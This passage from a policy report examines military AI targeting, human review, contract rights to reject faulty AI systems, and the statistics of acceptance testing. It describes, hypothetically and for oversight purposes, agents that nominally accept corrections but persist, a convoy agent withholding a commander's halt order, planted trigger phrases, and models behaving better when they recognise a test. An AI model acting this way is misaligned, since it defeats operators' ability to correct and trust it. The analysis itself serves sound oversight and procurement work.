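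A Maven user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then orders the strike through the same interface. Until then, a user who has doubts can stop the strike simply by not ordering it. Afterwards, stopping it depends on reaching the pilot by radio, or on whether the missile can still be recalled.

Correcting the software may be more important than stopping a single strike. If an analyst learns that a building is now a school, the system has to remove it from every target list, including copies at other headquarters, and the analyst needs confirmation that it has been removed. Maven's video feeds let users watch the effects of a strike, but they confirm only that the bomb hit the building, which is too late to correct a mistaken target. A purchasing office could test removal before accepting the system by cancelling 100 planted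 targets and counting how many are still on any list a minute later.

### Whether people question the machine

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they use it to disagree with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. Psychologists were measuring it long before language models existed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some alone and others with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of them, although both groups' instruments showed the same thing. Some students also followed the aid's bad advice when the other instruments contradicted it. Missing what the aid fails to point out is probably the more worrying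 error for targeting, since a school that the software fails to flag looks just like any other building on the list.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short training course could make them worse reviewers than no course.

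Neither experiment used targeting officers, who have professional training and know that people may die as a result of their decisions. They also work under much more pressure, so it is hard to guess whether they would do better or worse. An armed force could find out by planting wrong targets in an exercise and comparing how many its officers catch with and without the software.

The answer would bear directly on the department's main defence of its approach. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, told a conference in May that humans working alone make mistakes, as do machines, and that the department wants a team in which a human always analyses the situation. According to Breaking Defense, he believes each can check the other. Suppose the software gets 20 targets in 1,000 wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors would let two through, while reviewers who catch half would let ten through. A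 human-machine team could still make fewer mistakes than humans working alone, but the public record doesn't show whether it does.

### Measuring control while a mission is under way

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring human control continuously, rather than treating it as either present or absent. It focuses on agents built on language models and identifies six ways to lose control of them. An agent may misread an instruction, formally accept a correction but carry on much as before, or trust its own evidence over its operator's judgment. A series of small, permitted actions may have an irreversible combined effect. During a long mission, the operator's understanding of what the agent is doing may become outdated. In a swarm, one agent's strange behaviour may trigger defensive reactions in the others until the operator loses control of all of them.

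Sahoo gives each of these a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The measure for corrections starts from a ratio, the change in behaviour that occurred divided by the change that the operator wanted. If a commander orders a drone to turn its sensors away from a false target and it moves only 40% of its sensor time, the ratio is 0.4. The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six measures:

CQS = min(*n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub>, *n*<sub>3</sub>, *n*<sub>4</sub>, *n*<sub>5</sub>, *n*<sub>6</sub>)

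Taking the lowest score prevents five good results from hiding a bad one. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8, people check on the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they need explicit permission for each action, and below 0.2, they fall back on preset safe behaviour. Software outside the agent enforces these limits so that the agent can't plan its way around them. The governance system would also send "control probes", harmless corrections that look like routine orders, to test whether the agents still respond.

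This proposal is untested. Sahoo illustrates it with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false data. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, and the system restricts the drones. The commander then resets the beliefs of the drone that resisted correction, and the score recovers to 0.86. Sahoo chose these numbers, so they aren't evidence of how real drones would behave.

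Sahoo's thresholds have a problem. The drone that ignored most of its correction still scored 0.67 for following corrections, because Sahoo divides its ratio of 0.4 by a target of 0.6. On its own, that score would have led only to closer monitoring. The restrictions came from a different score, which tracks how closely the drones' beliefs match the commander's and had fallen to 0.58. A buyer who cared mainly about obedience would want a target higher than 0.6.

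The belief measure also suits decision support poorly because an agent's score falls when it disagrees strongly with its operator, even if the agent is right. Analysts use a system like Maven partly because it may detect things they miss. The correction ratio would carry over much better. If analysts flag ten buildings as schools and the system drops only four from its target lists, it scores 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections before certifying an agent, and a purchasing office could write that threshold into a contract.

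### Is human command enough?

Those who think existing arrangements are adequate point to duties that commanders already have. Anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that the military had to stay ahead in AI and listed "targeting cycles" among its uses (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

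This position makes clear who is in charge. But a commander can be responsible for a decision without having had a real chance to examine it, which also makes it harder to say who should answer for a mistake. Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

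Others would keep some kinds of AI out of weapons altogether. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, opposes generative AI in weapons, as does Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was confident the department's review would have caught a drone that attacked its operator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects more narrowly that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" today. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him and adds that the department is not publicly known to use frontier models in such weapons.

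Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but did not rule out recommending targets to a human. This distinction makes sense if the human catches the model's errors, so anyone who shares Amodei's view has a strong interest in knowing how often reviewers catch them.

### What Congress might require

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. It would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and go beyond it in several places. Operators would need clear procedures to terminate and disable every function of a weapon, and timely information about the quality of the data behind its output. That information could have been useful before the school strike. The system would keep records of its target data, its decision logic and its operators' actions. If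 an uncrewed weapon lost communications, it could not select and engage targets that an authorised human had not already chosen. Senior officials would have to approve semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, with some exceptions.

The bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. It defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, who might be a four-star general in a campaign like the one against Iran. That officer would have to review and analyse any strike on a previously unauthorised target. With 1,000 new targets in a day, the general would have 86 seconds for each (top row of the table), even working all 24 hours. Approving targets by class would be quicker, but the general would then not be examining individual targets.

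It is also unclear whether the bill would cover Maven. Its rules apply only to autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". Maven seems to use AI this way, but the bill's definitions do not make clear whether software that serves many weapons counts as such a weapon system. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could easily conclude that it does not, in which case the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe would remain.

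The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, which finished its draft of the annual defence bill two days later. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows a different bill, from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A purchasing office might find that repository more useful than another promise of human judgment, because it could show that a fault had already appeared in someone else's unit.

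## What legal right does a defence buyer have to refuse or return an AI system?

US law supports a purchasing office that rejects an AI system because of a fault it finds before accepting it. Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The rewritten quality rules in the *FAR Overhaul* require agencies to reject supplies and services that do not conform to the contract, with limited exceptions.

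After acceptance, the office's rights depend on the kind of contract it signed. Weapons built to military order are usually bought under traditional supply contracts. Software that the vendor also sells to the public is covered by lighter rules for commercial products. The Department of Defense has obtained several of the most advanced models through other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts exempt from most of the standard rules.

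The quality rules also grade faults by seriousness. A "critical nonconformance" is one likely to endanger the people who use, maintain or depend on a product, or to prevent a vital mission. This definition clearly covers an agent that sends its own side's trucks down a mined road, but it applies less easily to one that helps an officer compile files on protesters, because the protesters neither use the agent nor depend on it.

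### Rejection under a traditional contract

The standard clause for larger fixed-price supply contracts is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026). Until the government accepts a product, it may inspect and test it at any stage, including during manufacture. If the product does not conform to the contract, the government can reject it or make the vendor correct it at the vendor's expense. The vendor must also keep records of its own inspections and show them on request.

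A vendor that offers a rejected product again must disclose the earlier rejection. This disclosure rule is more useful for AI than for rifles, because a vendor can retrain a rejected model and resubmit it under a new version number, which can make it look like a different product.

Acceptance is then "conclusive", with four exceptions: latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and anything else the contract provides for. (A gross mistake amounting to fraud is, roughly, a vendor's error so serious that the law treats it like fraud even without intent to deceive.) Where an exception applies, the government can demand free correction or replacement, or repayment of a fair share of the price. If the vendor fails to act, and still has not done so within ten days of a formal notice, the government can have someone else do the work and charge the vendor. That threat is weak for a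 proprietary model, because usually only the vendor can retrain it.

To use the latent-defect exception, the government has to show that the fault breached the contract, that it was already there at acceptance, and that a reasonable inspection would not have found it. The kinds of fault that an AI agent can have fare quite differently:

- A hidden loyalty or a planted trigger phrase fits well, because it is in the model from the start and ordinary tests can easily miss it.
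- Misalignment is more arguable. The game-playing agent that ran past its coin had learned the wrong goal in training, so the defect was always present. But a vendor could reply that the agent did exactly what it had done in every test, and that the buyer changed the game.
- An ordinary error may not be a defect at all. If the contract requires the convoy-planning agent to report at least 97% of dangers, it can miss a mine and still conform.

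What counts as a reasonable inspection will also change as testing methods improve. If researchers publish an inexpensive way to find trigger phrases and a purchasing office does not use it, a phrase that would have been a latent defect the year before may now be a patent one, meaning a defect the buyer should have found. The buyer would then bear the loss.

The last exception is probably the most useful, because the parties can write it themselves. A contract could let the government return any version that acts outside its permissions within two years of acceptance, even if a test could have caught the fault. This would avoid a dispute over what a reasonable tester would have done in 2026.

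### Commercial products, and which rules now apply

The best-known rule for commercial purchases is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.402 Acceptance* (2026), which is based on the assumption that the government will rely on the vendor's assurances that a product conforms. The government can still refuse a nonconforming item, but the rule describes relying on the vendor as suitable mainly for "noncomplex" products. For complex products or those in critical applications, which would include targeting software, the contracting officer has to add other inspection procedures and make sure that the remedies after acceptance protect the government.

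The department no longer uses this rule. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* has required its contracting officers to follow a rewritten Part 12 since 1 February 2026. This requirement lasts until someone rescinds the memo or the FAR itself changes. In the rewritten version, section 12.402 gives guidance on very small purchases. The government's website still showed the old acceptance rule in an edition dated 13 March 2026, so it is easy to look up the wrong rule.

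Under the new quality rule, 12.105 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), officers are to let vendors use their own quality systems for products as far as practicable. For commercial services, which probably include most hosted AI, officers are to rely on the vendor to do all the testing needed before it presents the service. Rule 12.105 does not instruct officers to write special procedures for critical applications.

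The government relies on the vendor only for testing before the product is offered, and can still run its own tests between then and acceptance. The rewritten quality rules also still call for higher standards for complex or critical items. They define a complex item as one whose qualities are "not wholly visible in the end item", which describes a neural network well. But the standards they give as examples, such as ISO 9001, concern how a company manages its work, and meeting them would not show whether a model was misaligned. Part 12 also overrides any other part of the FAR that conflicts with it. An officer can still get a serious acceptance test, but may have to argue for it.

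The buyer's rights after acceptance come from a different clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212–4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items* (2002). The government can require free repair or replacement, but it must act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it, and before any substantial change in the item's condition, unless the defect caused the change. These limits are stricter than the traditional clause, but the buyer does not have to prove that an inspection would have missed the fault.

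Koses (2025) writes in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 12*, a memo for the General Services Administration, that the overhaul kept clause 52.212-4 "with plain language and other edits". On 20 January 2026, the defence department adopted its own deviation for the part of the FAR that contains the clauses (Department of War, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, 2025). A contract normally keeps the clauses the parties signed, so two offices using the same chatbot may have different rights if one bought it a few months earlier.

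The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 52* (2025) sets firmer limits for commercial contracts that pay the vendor by the hour. The government is presumed to have accepted the work 60 days after delivery, and it can demand correction until six months after it accepts the last delivery, unless the contract sets another period. It also has to pay for most of the repair, because the vendor gives up only its profit, set at 10% of the hourly rate unless the parties agree otherwise. If a fix takes 1,000 hours at $200 an hour, the government pays $180,000 to have the faulty software corrected. The vendor must fix a fault for free, at any time, if it resulted from fraud, bad faith or wilful misconduct by managers, or from staff whom managers had reason to think were habitually careless or unqualified.

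Where a requirement appears in a commercial contract also matters, because some documents override others when they conflict. The schedule of what the government is buying ranks first and the technical specification ranks last, below the addenda, which often include software licences. If the specification requires an agent to stop within two seconds and the licence disclaims any promise about the agent's behaviour, the licence could take precedence. A careful office would put the stopping time in the schedule. It could also use an addendum to replace the standard acceptance paragraph, which addenda also outrank.

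These commercial rules may cover even AI that only the military would buy, because the department's memo lets officers treat goods and services from "nontraditional" contractors as commercial. These contractors are, broadly, firms that have not recently done defence work under full government cost accounting. A start-up's battle-planning agent could therefore be bought under the lighter rules designed for office software.

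### When the product changes every week

These clauses work best for a product that stays the same after delivery. A hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers, looks more like a service. The FAR has a separate clause for fixed-price services, 52.246-4, under which the government can make the vendor redo faulty work, or can reduce the price if redoing it would not fix the defect. Redoing the work is less useful when the fault is bad advice, for example about a minefield, because someone may already have acted on it.

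It can also be hard to tell when acceptance happens. Suppose the vendor updates the model weekly under a contract with the 60-day presumption. By the time the buyer is presumed to have accepted the first version, the vendor has replaced it with eight more in turn. If the contract provides for testing only the first version, the other eight have gone into use without anyone accepting them.

The buyer could treat every update as a new delivery, but would then need 52 acceptance tests a year. It could instead freeze one version for six months while testing the next, but would go without improvements and perhaps security fixes during that time. The best option seems to be a short automatic test for each update, with a full test whenever the vendor retrains the model or the short test shows a marked change in behaviour. The White House's June memorandum offers some support for this, since it requires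 government approval before a company materially modifies a system that troops depend on, though someone would still have to define "materially".

Fine-tuning, in which the buyer trains the model further on its own data, raises the question of whether the buyer has made a substantial change to the model. There does not seem to be a decided case on this. The vendor can argue that the buyer has deliberately altered the model's behaviour, much as if it had re-machined an aircraft part, and so can't return it. The buyer can answer that many fine-tuning methods leave the original model untouched and add a small separate file, which the buyer can remove.

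Testers could settle most disputes over whether the buyer's fine-tuning caused a fault by running the same 1,000 missions on the original model and the fine-tuned one. If the original exceeds its permissions 40 times and the fine-tuned model 41 times, the fine-tuning did not cause the fault. If only the fine-tuned model exceeds them, the vendor has a good defence.

Buyers who never fine-tune a system also face a risk, because the condition in the 52.212-4 wording applies no matter who makes the substantial change. Read literally, it means a vendor's own weekly update could end the buyer's right to have last week's fault repaired. A court might well refuse to let a vendor benefit in this way, but a purchasing office can avoid the risk by adding a sentence to the contract stating that neither updates nor approved fine-tuning count as a substantial change.

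### A fault that appears six months later

Suppose a vendor delivers the convoy-planning agent on 2 March 2026 under a three-year, $12 million contract that forbids the agent to act outside its written permissions. Testers run 3,000 missions without a breach, and the purchasing office accepts the agent on 30 March. The vendor then updates it most weeks, and in June a brigade fine-tunes it on local radio procedures. On 2 October a commander orders a convoy to halt. The agent withholds the order from the drivers, and four trucks hit mines.

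The buyer's plain right to reject the March delivery ended on 30 March. Any remaining right depends on when the fault entered the system, so testers would replay the October mission on each earlier version to find out when that was.

| What the replay shows | Traditional supply clause | Commercial clause |
|---|---|---|
| The March version has the fault | Free correction or partial repayment, if reasonable tests would have missed it | Free repair or replacement, if the office acts promptly and there has been no substantial change |
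| A later update introduced it | Rejection of that update if the office has not accepted it, otherwise as above | Refusal of that update if the office has not accepted it, otherwise as above |
| Only the fine-tuned version has it | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Nobody kept the earlier versions | The same rights as in the first row, but little chance of proving the case | The same rights as in the first row, but little chance of proving the case |

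In the buyer's best case under the traditional clause, then, it can get the March version corrected or recover part of the price. A full refund is unlikely after six months of use. (Compensation for the trucks or for injured soldiers is a matter of liability, which follows other rules.)

If the contract paid by the hour, the six-month period for demanding correction would have ended on 30 September, two days before the accident. The office could argue that each update was a delivery, so the period had not begun. The vendor would presumably call the updates maintenance. Under the ordinary commercial clause, the vendor might instead argue that its updates had substantially changed the product, and the office might call them trivial.

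Proving the fault could also take a lot of testing. If the agent withholds a stop order in one mission out of 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 simulated missions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Replaying the logs from 2 October takes much less work, but language models often give different answers to the same input, so one clean replay would not prove that the March version was free of the fault. The office's best protection is to require, before signing, that the vendor keep the logs and a working copy of every version it deploys.

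### Other transaction agreements

Congress lets the department use other transaction agreements mainly for research and prototypes, so that it can work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. Each FAR clause above applies only if the parties copy it into the agreement, so the buyer may have no right to reject a prototype, or a stronger right than the FAR offers. An agreement might, for instance, let the department withhold each payment until the model passes a test that the government designed.

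The law also gives the buyer some leverage at the end of a prototype project. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the vendor completes it successfully, the department can award that vendor a production contract without holding another competition. A buyer could define success as passing a test of whether the system stops when ordered, and a vendor whose system failed would lose the chance to receive the larger contract this way.

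In 2025 the department signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents later obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The prototypes became the basis for tools on the department's classified networks.

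The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a document concerning modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", and the document defined those models as designed for national security and having "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI and the department both deny that this was ever a binding term. OpenAI says the department proposed the wording in a draft and removed it after the company rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and some days after that told the reporters it was not final. A separate document shows that both parties agreed to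 some version of P00003 on 6 February 2026. Without the final text, the denials are plausible but impossible to check. The version The Intercept received is still good evidence of what the department wanted.

It is also a poor acceptance term, regardless of its aim. It neither sets a number for "minimal" nor lists the requests the model should accept, so the department could call almost any refusal a breach and OpenAI could call almost any refusal rate minimal. If it had been binding, it would have reversed the usual idea of a right of return, because the department could have tried to reject a model for refusing to help spy on citizens but not for agreeing to help.

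Another amendment, dated 27 February, covers the classified networks. It keeps the heading on testing and refinement, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it, along with a whole section called "System Oversight". The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section. The Intercept's report mentions no test that a model must pass, no procedure for acceptance or rejection, and no terms on termination, though these may be in the redacted text.

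Some of the language OpenAI itself has published is clearer. *Our agreement with the Department of War* extends the limit on surveillance to tracking Americans through personal data that the government buys commercially. But like the rest of that limit, this binds the department rather than the model, so it gives no ground for rejecting the system.

### When the buyer helps to build the product

The four agreements cover more than the sale of software. The companies may receive military test data and briefings on missions and threats. The department receives advice on its AI strategy and forecasts of the risks new models could bring. All four contracts describe "iterative refinement" of models for uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. OpenAI's February amendment also provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands.

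This kind of collaborative contract has advantages for a buyer worried about misalignment. The buyer's staff see the model long before acceptance, and an engineer in the headquarters can fix a fault in days. The department may also learn enough to write better requirements next time.

Collaboration between a defence department and a vendor makes an AI system harder to send back. If the department supplied the data and helped refine the model, the vendor can argue that the department caused the fault. Officials who saw the model misbehave in a joint exercise will struggle to argue later that the defect was latent. And when a company engineer helps a unit set up an AI agent, it may be unclear whether the vendor delivered a faulty agent or the unit built one with some help.

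Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf prefers independent assessment. A buyer could still use these forecasts as leads to follow up, but they would be a bad basis for accepting a system.

A collaborative contract can preserve the buyer's right to reject if the people who refine the model with the vendor are not the ones who decide whether to accept it. The contract should also record who supplied which data and who approved each change. A collaborating buyer most needs to be able to rule out the case in the table's third row, where the buyer gets nothing.

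### The British conditions

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses standard contract terms called DEFCONs. Under DEFCON 524, the ministry can reject deliveries that do not conform to the contract. It must do so within the time the contract sets or, if the contract sets none, within a reasonable time. Under DEFCON 525, acceptance follows the procedure in the contract. If the contract has no procedure, the ministry accepts a product by doing something inconsistent with the contractor's ownership of it, or by letting the time for rejection run out.

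Delay is therefore riskier for the British buyer than for the American one, since under the American supply clause the government's failure to inspect does not release the vendor from responsibility. DEFCON 525 also has no equivalent of the American exception for latent defects. Once the ministry has accepted a faulty product, it would normally have to rely on a warranty or claim damages rather than return it.

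The ownership test is hard to apply to AI. A squadron that repaints a vehicle is treating it as its own, and fine-tuning a model might count as the same thing. If so, a squadron could accept a model by accident on its first day of use. But the vendor normally keeps ownership of licensed software, so perhaps no ordinary use is inconsistent with that ownership, and only the time limit matters. The ministry can avoid this uncertainty by writing an acceptance procedure into every AI contract. Goussac and Boulanin's advice to settle testable requirements before inviting bids is especially valuable here, because the British terms leave so much to that procedure.

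### Would strict terms drive vendors away?

The main argument against stronger rights of return is that the best AI companies don't need military customers. They sell the same models to businesses and the public, and a contract worth up to $200 million is small compared with those sales. Every special term adds legal work, a separate version to maintain, and a risk that is hard to price, since nobody can promise that a model will always work as intended. Some companies would therefore decline to bid, leaving soldiers with worse software.

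American policy largely accepts this argument. Even before the overhaul, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 12* (2025) limited commercial contracts, as far as practicable, to clauses required by law or consistent with ordinary commercial practice. Koses counts 46 clauses and provisions that the overhaul removed from commercial contracts, a cut of about 30%. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the effort "complete and revolutionary" in the Department of War's *DoW Rollout of RFO Class Deviations* (2025).

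The record of the four AI companies suggests otherwise, though the sample is small. They accepted terms on sharing information and advising the military that are far more intrusive than an acceptance test. By its own account, OpenAI objected to a clause, got it removed and signed. Anthropic did refuse a follow-up deal, but its reason was that the department would not accept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge overturned the designation in August. A vendor deciding whether to bid might worry more about that episode than about a right of return.

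The cost of such a right also depends on how the buyer writes it. Keeping old versions and giving notice of updates should be cheap, but unlimited refunds for any harm would be expensive. The $12 million convoy contract, for example, could let the government recover half the price if the agent broke its permissions within two years. A vendor that puts the chance of this at 1% should expect the term to cost it about $60,000. If it asks for an extra $1.2 million, it either thinks the chance is nearer 20% or is very averse to risk, and the purchasing office would want to know which.

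Aversion to risk could easily lead a start-up to refuse a contract with a refund term. A $6 million refund that OpenAI would hardly notice might bankrupt a small company, so the term could push small firms out and leave the department more dependent on large ones. A buyer could reduce this danger by paying in stages and withholding the later payments, so that a small vendor never has to return money it has already spent.

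## How much can acceptance testing show?

The purchasing office in the convoy example accepted its agent after 3,000 simulated missions without a breach. That record cannot rule out a rare fault, but with a few lines of algebra the office can use it to calculate a likely upper limit on how often the agent will break its permissions.

### What a clean test rules out

As before, let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on any one mission, so that its chance of completing *n* independent missions cleanly is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

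(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* clean missions, the buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean missions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number as 29,956, compared with 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 299 for 1 in 100. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The approximation slightly overstates the limit for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, notes that after 20 clean trials it gives 15%, while the exact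 limit is 13.9%.

The 95% is the test's chance of rejecting an agent that fails once in 1,000 missions, so such an agent will pass a 3,000-mission test about one time in 20. This doesn't mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be more reliable than that. If every vendor submitted an agent with that failure rate, every agent that passed would have it too. A vendor could also keep resubmitting the same agent under new version numbers, and would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. This is a good reason to enforce the rule that vendors must disclose earlier rejections.

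A test that allows no failures can also reject good products. An agent that fails once in 10,000 missions has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. For less serious requirements, the buyer could allow one failure and run about 4,750 missions instead. That gives the same protection against the bad agent but rejects the good one only about 8% of the time.

### What 3,000 clean missions leave open

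A headquarters that used the agent 1,000 times a day would run as many missions in three days as the testers ran before acceptance. The table shows how often the agent could fail in service after passing tests of various lengths.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | What that rate would mean at 1,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 failures a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 failure a day |
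| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 failure every 10 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 failure every 100 days |
| 1.1 million | 1 in 365,000 | 1 failure a year |

These figures are upper limits, and an agent that passed might never fail. But after 3,000 missions without a failure, the office still can't justify promising a commander fewer than about 365 failures a year. That rate might be acceptable if a failure means a late delivery, but not if it means sending trucks down a mined road.

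Longer tests are practical only in a simulator. If a simulated mission takes one minute, a single computer can run 30,000 of them in three weeks. An army that sent out 20 real convoys a day would need more than four years to run as many.

For some systems even a simulator is too slow. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy in real time would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* reached a similar result for driverless cars, which would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence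 Science and Technology Laboratory, is a little more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Military buyers will often be looking for much more common faults, and a modest-sized test works well for those. Of the eight public sets of AI model safety tests that Kaur looked at, seven have enough prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. None has enough to rule out 1 in 1,000, since the largest contains 2,100 prompts.

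A buyer can also learn more from each trial by using tougher tests. In Kaur's example, a team of experts attacks a system for as long as it likes, and succeeds against 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones. A good system is then nine times as likely as a bad one to survive the attack. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts, if the bad system fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the good one half as often. But the buyer has to know how often the experts succeed, which requires first having them attack a model known to have the fault. Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports this success rate.

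Test counts are rarely the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher points out that developers always take many precautions when they build a vehicle, so miles driven without failure add to confidence that people already have. This argument is weaker for a language model, because its developers cannot check its design for faults as a carmaker can. The researcher also defends the simple calculation as a check on overoptimistic claims, since it shows what the evidence would support under the best possible conditions.

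### When the calculation fails

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, testers notice every failure, service conditions match test conditions, and the system does not change. An AI agent can easily break all four assumptions.

Testers usually write a few dozen scenarios and then vary the details, so an agent that handles one version well will probably handle similar versions too. Kaur gives a standard correction for this, as a rough guide rather than an exact adjustment. If the missions come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 missions count as only about 880 independent ones, and the agent could be failing three times a day instead of once. If testers also overlook half the failures, the plausible failure rate doubles.

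Differences between test and service can do much more damage. Suppose the simulator never jams the agent's radio, an enemy jams it on 1% of real missions, and the agent always fails when that happens. The agent will pass any number of simulated missions and then fail ten times a day. A model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test would invalidate the calculation in the same way. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other roughly three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some of that difference is deliberate, because the benchmarks imitate attackers, but a clean score on them is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

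The assumption that the system stays the same would not hold under a contract with weekly updates. Butler and Finelli point out that if a system's failure rate changes over time, testers must measure it separately at each stage of the mission, which takes even more testing.

Memory is a less obvious kind of change. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous. Testers start it at each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever completing all four steps. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support the claim for only ten attempts. An agent that remembers yesterday's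 work, or keeps a password it found last week, is closer to the agent that keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in service than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their test cannot check it.

### Eight things that testers take for granted

Engineers who have to justify confidence in a system often write an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that links the two. For the convoy-planning agent, the claim might be that it stays within its permissions in service, and the evidence would be the 3,000 clean missions. For the argument, the engineers would have to explain why simulated missions are a good guide to real ones.

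Richard, Frase and colleagues identify that argument as the weak part for AI agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, most of them from American, British and NATO organisations, and examined what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that the features that make agents useful weaken all eight. The table applies the assumptions to the convoy-planning agent.

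| Group | What testers assume | How the agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort its behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | Two orders to move a fuel truck look alike, but one leaves a field hospital without power |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs it will receive | It consults an old message archive that nobody expected it to use |
| Specifiability | They know every tool and system it connects to | A unit links it to another database after acceptance |
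| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | A small difference in its first step leads to a completely different plan |
| Stability | Test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | What it remembers of past convoys alters its choices, though its software is the same |
| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | After weeks of urgent requests, it gives speed priority over safety |
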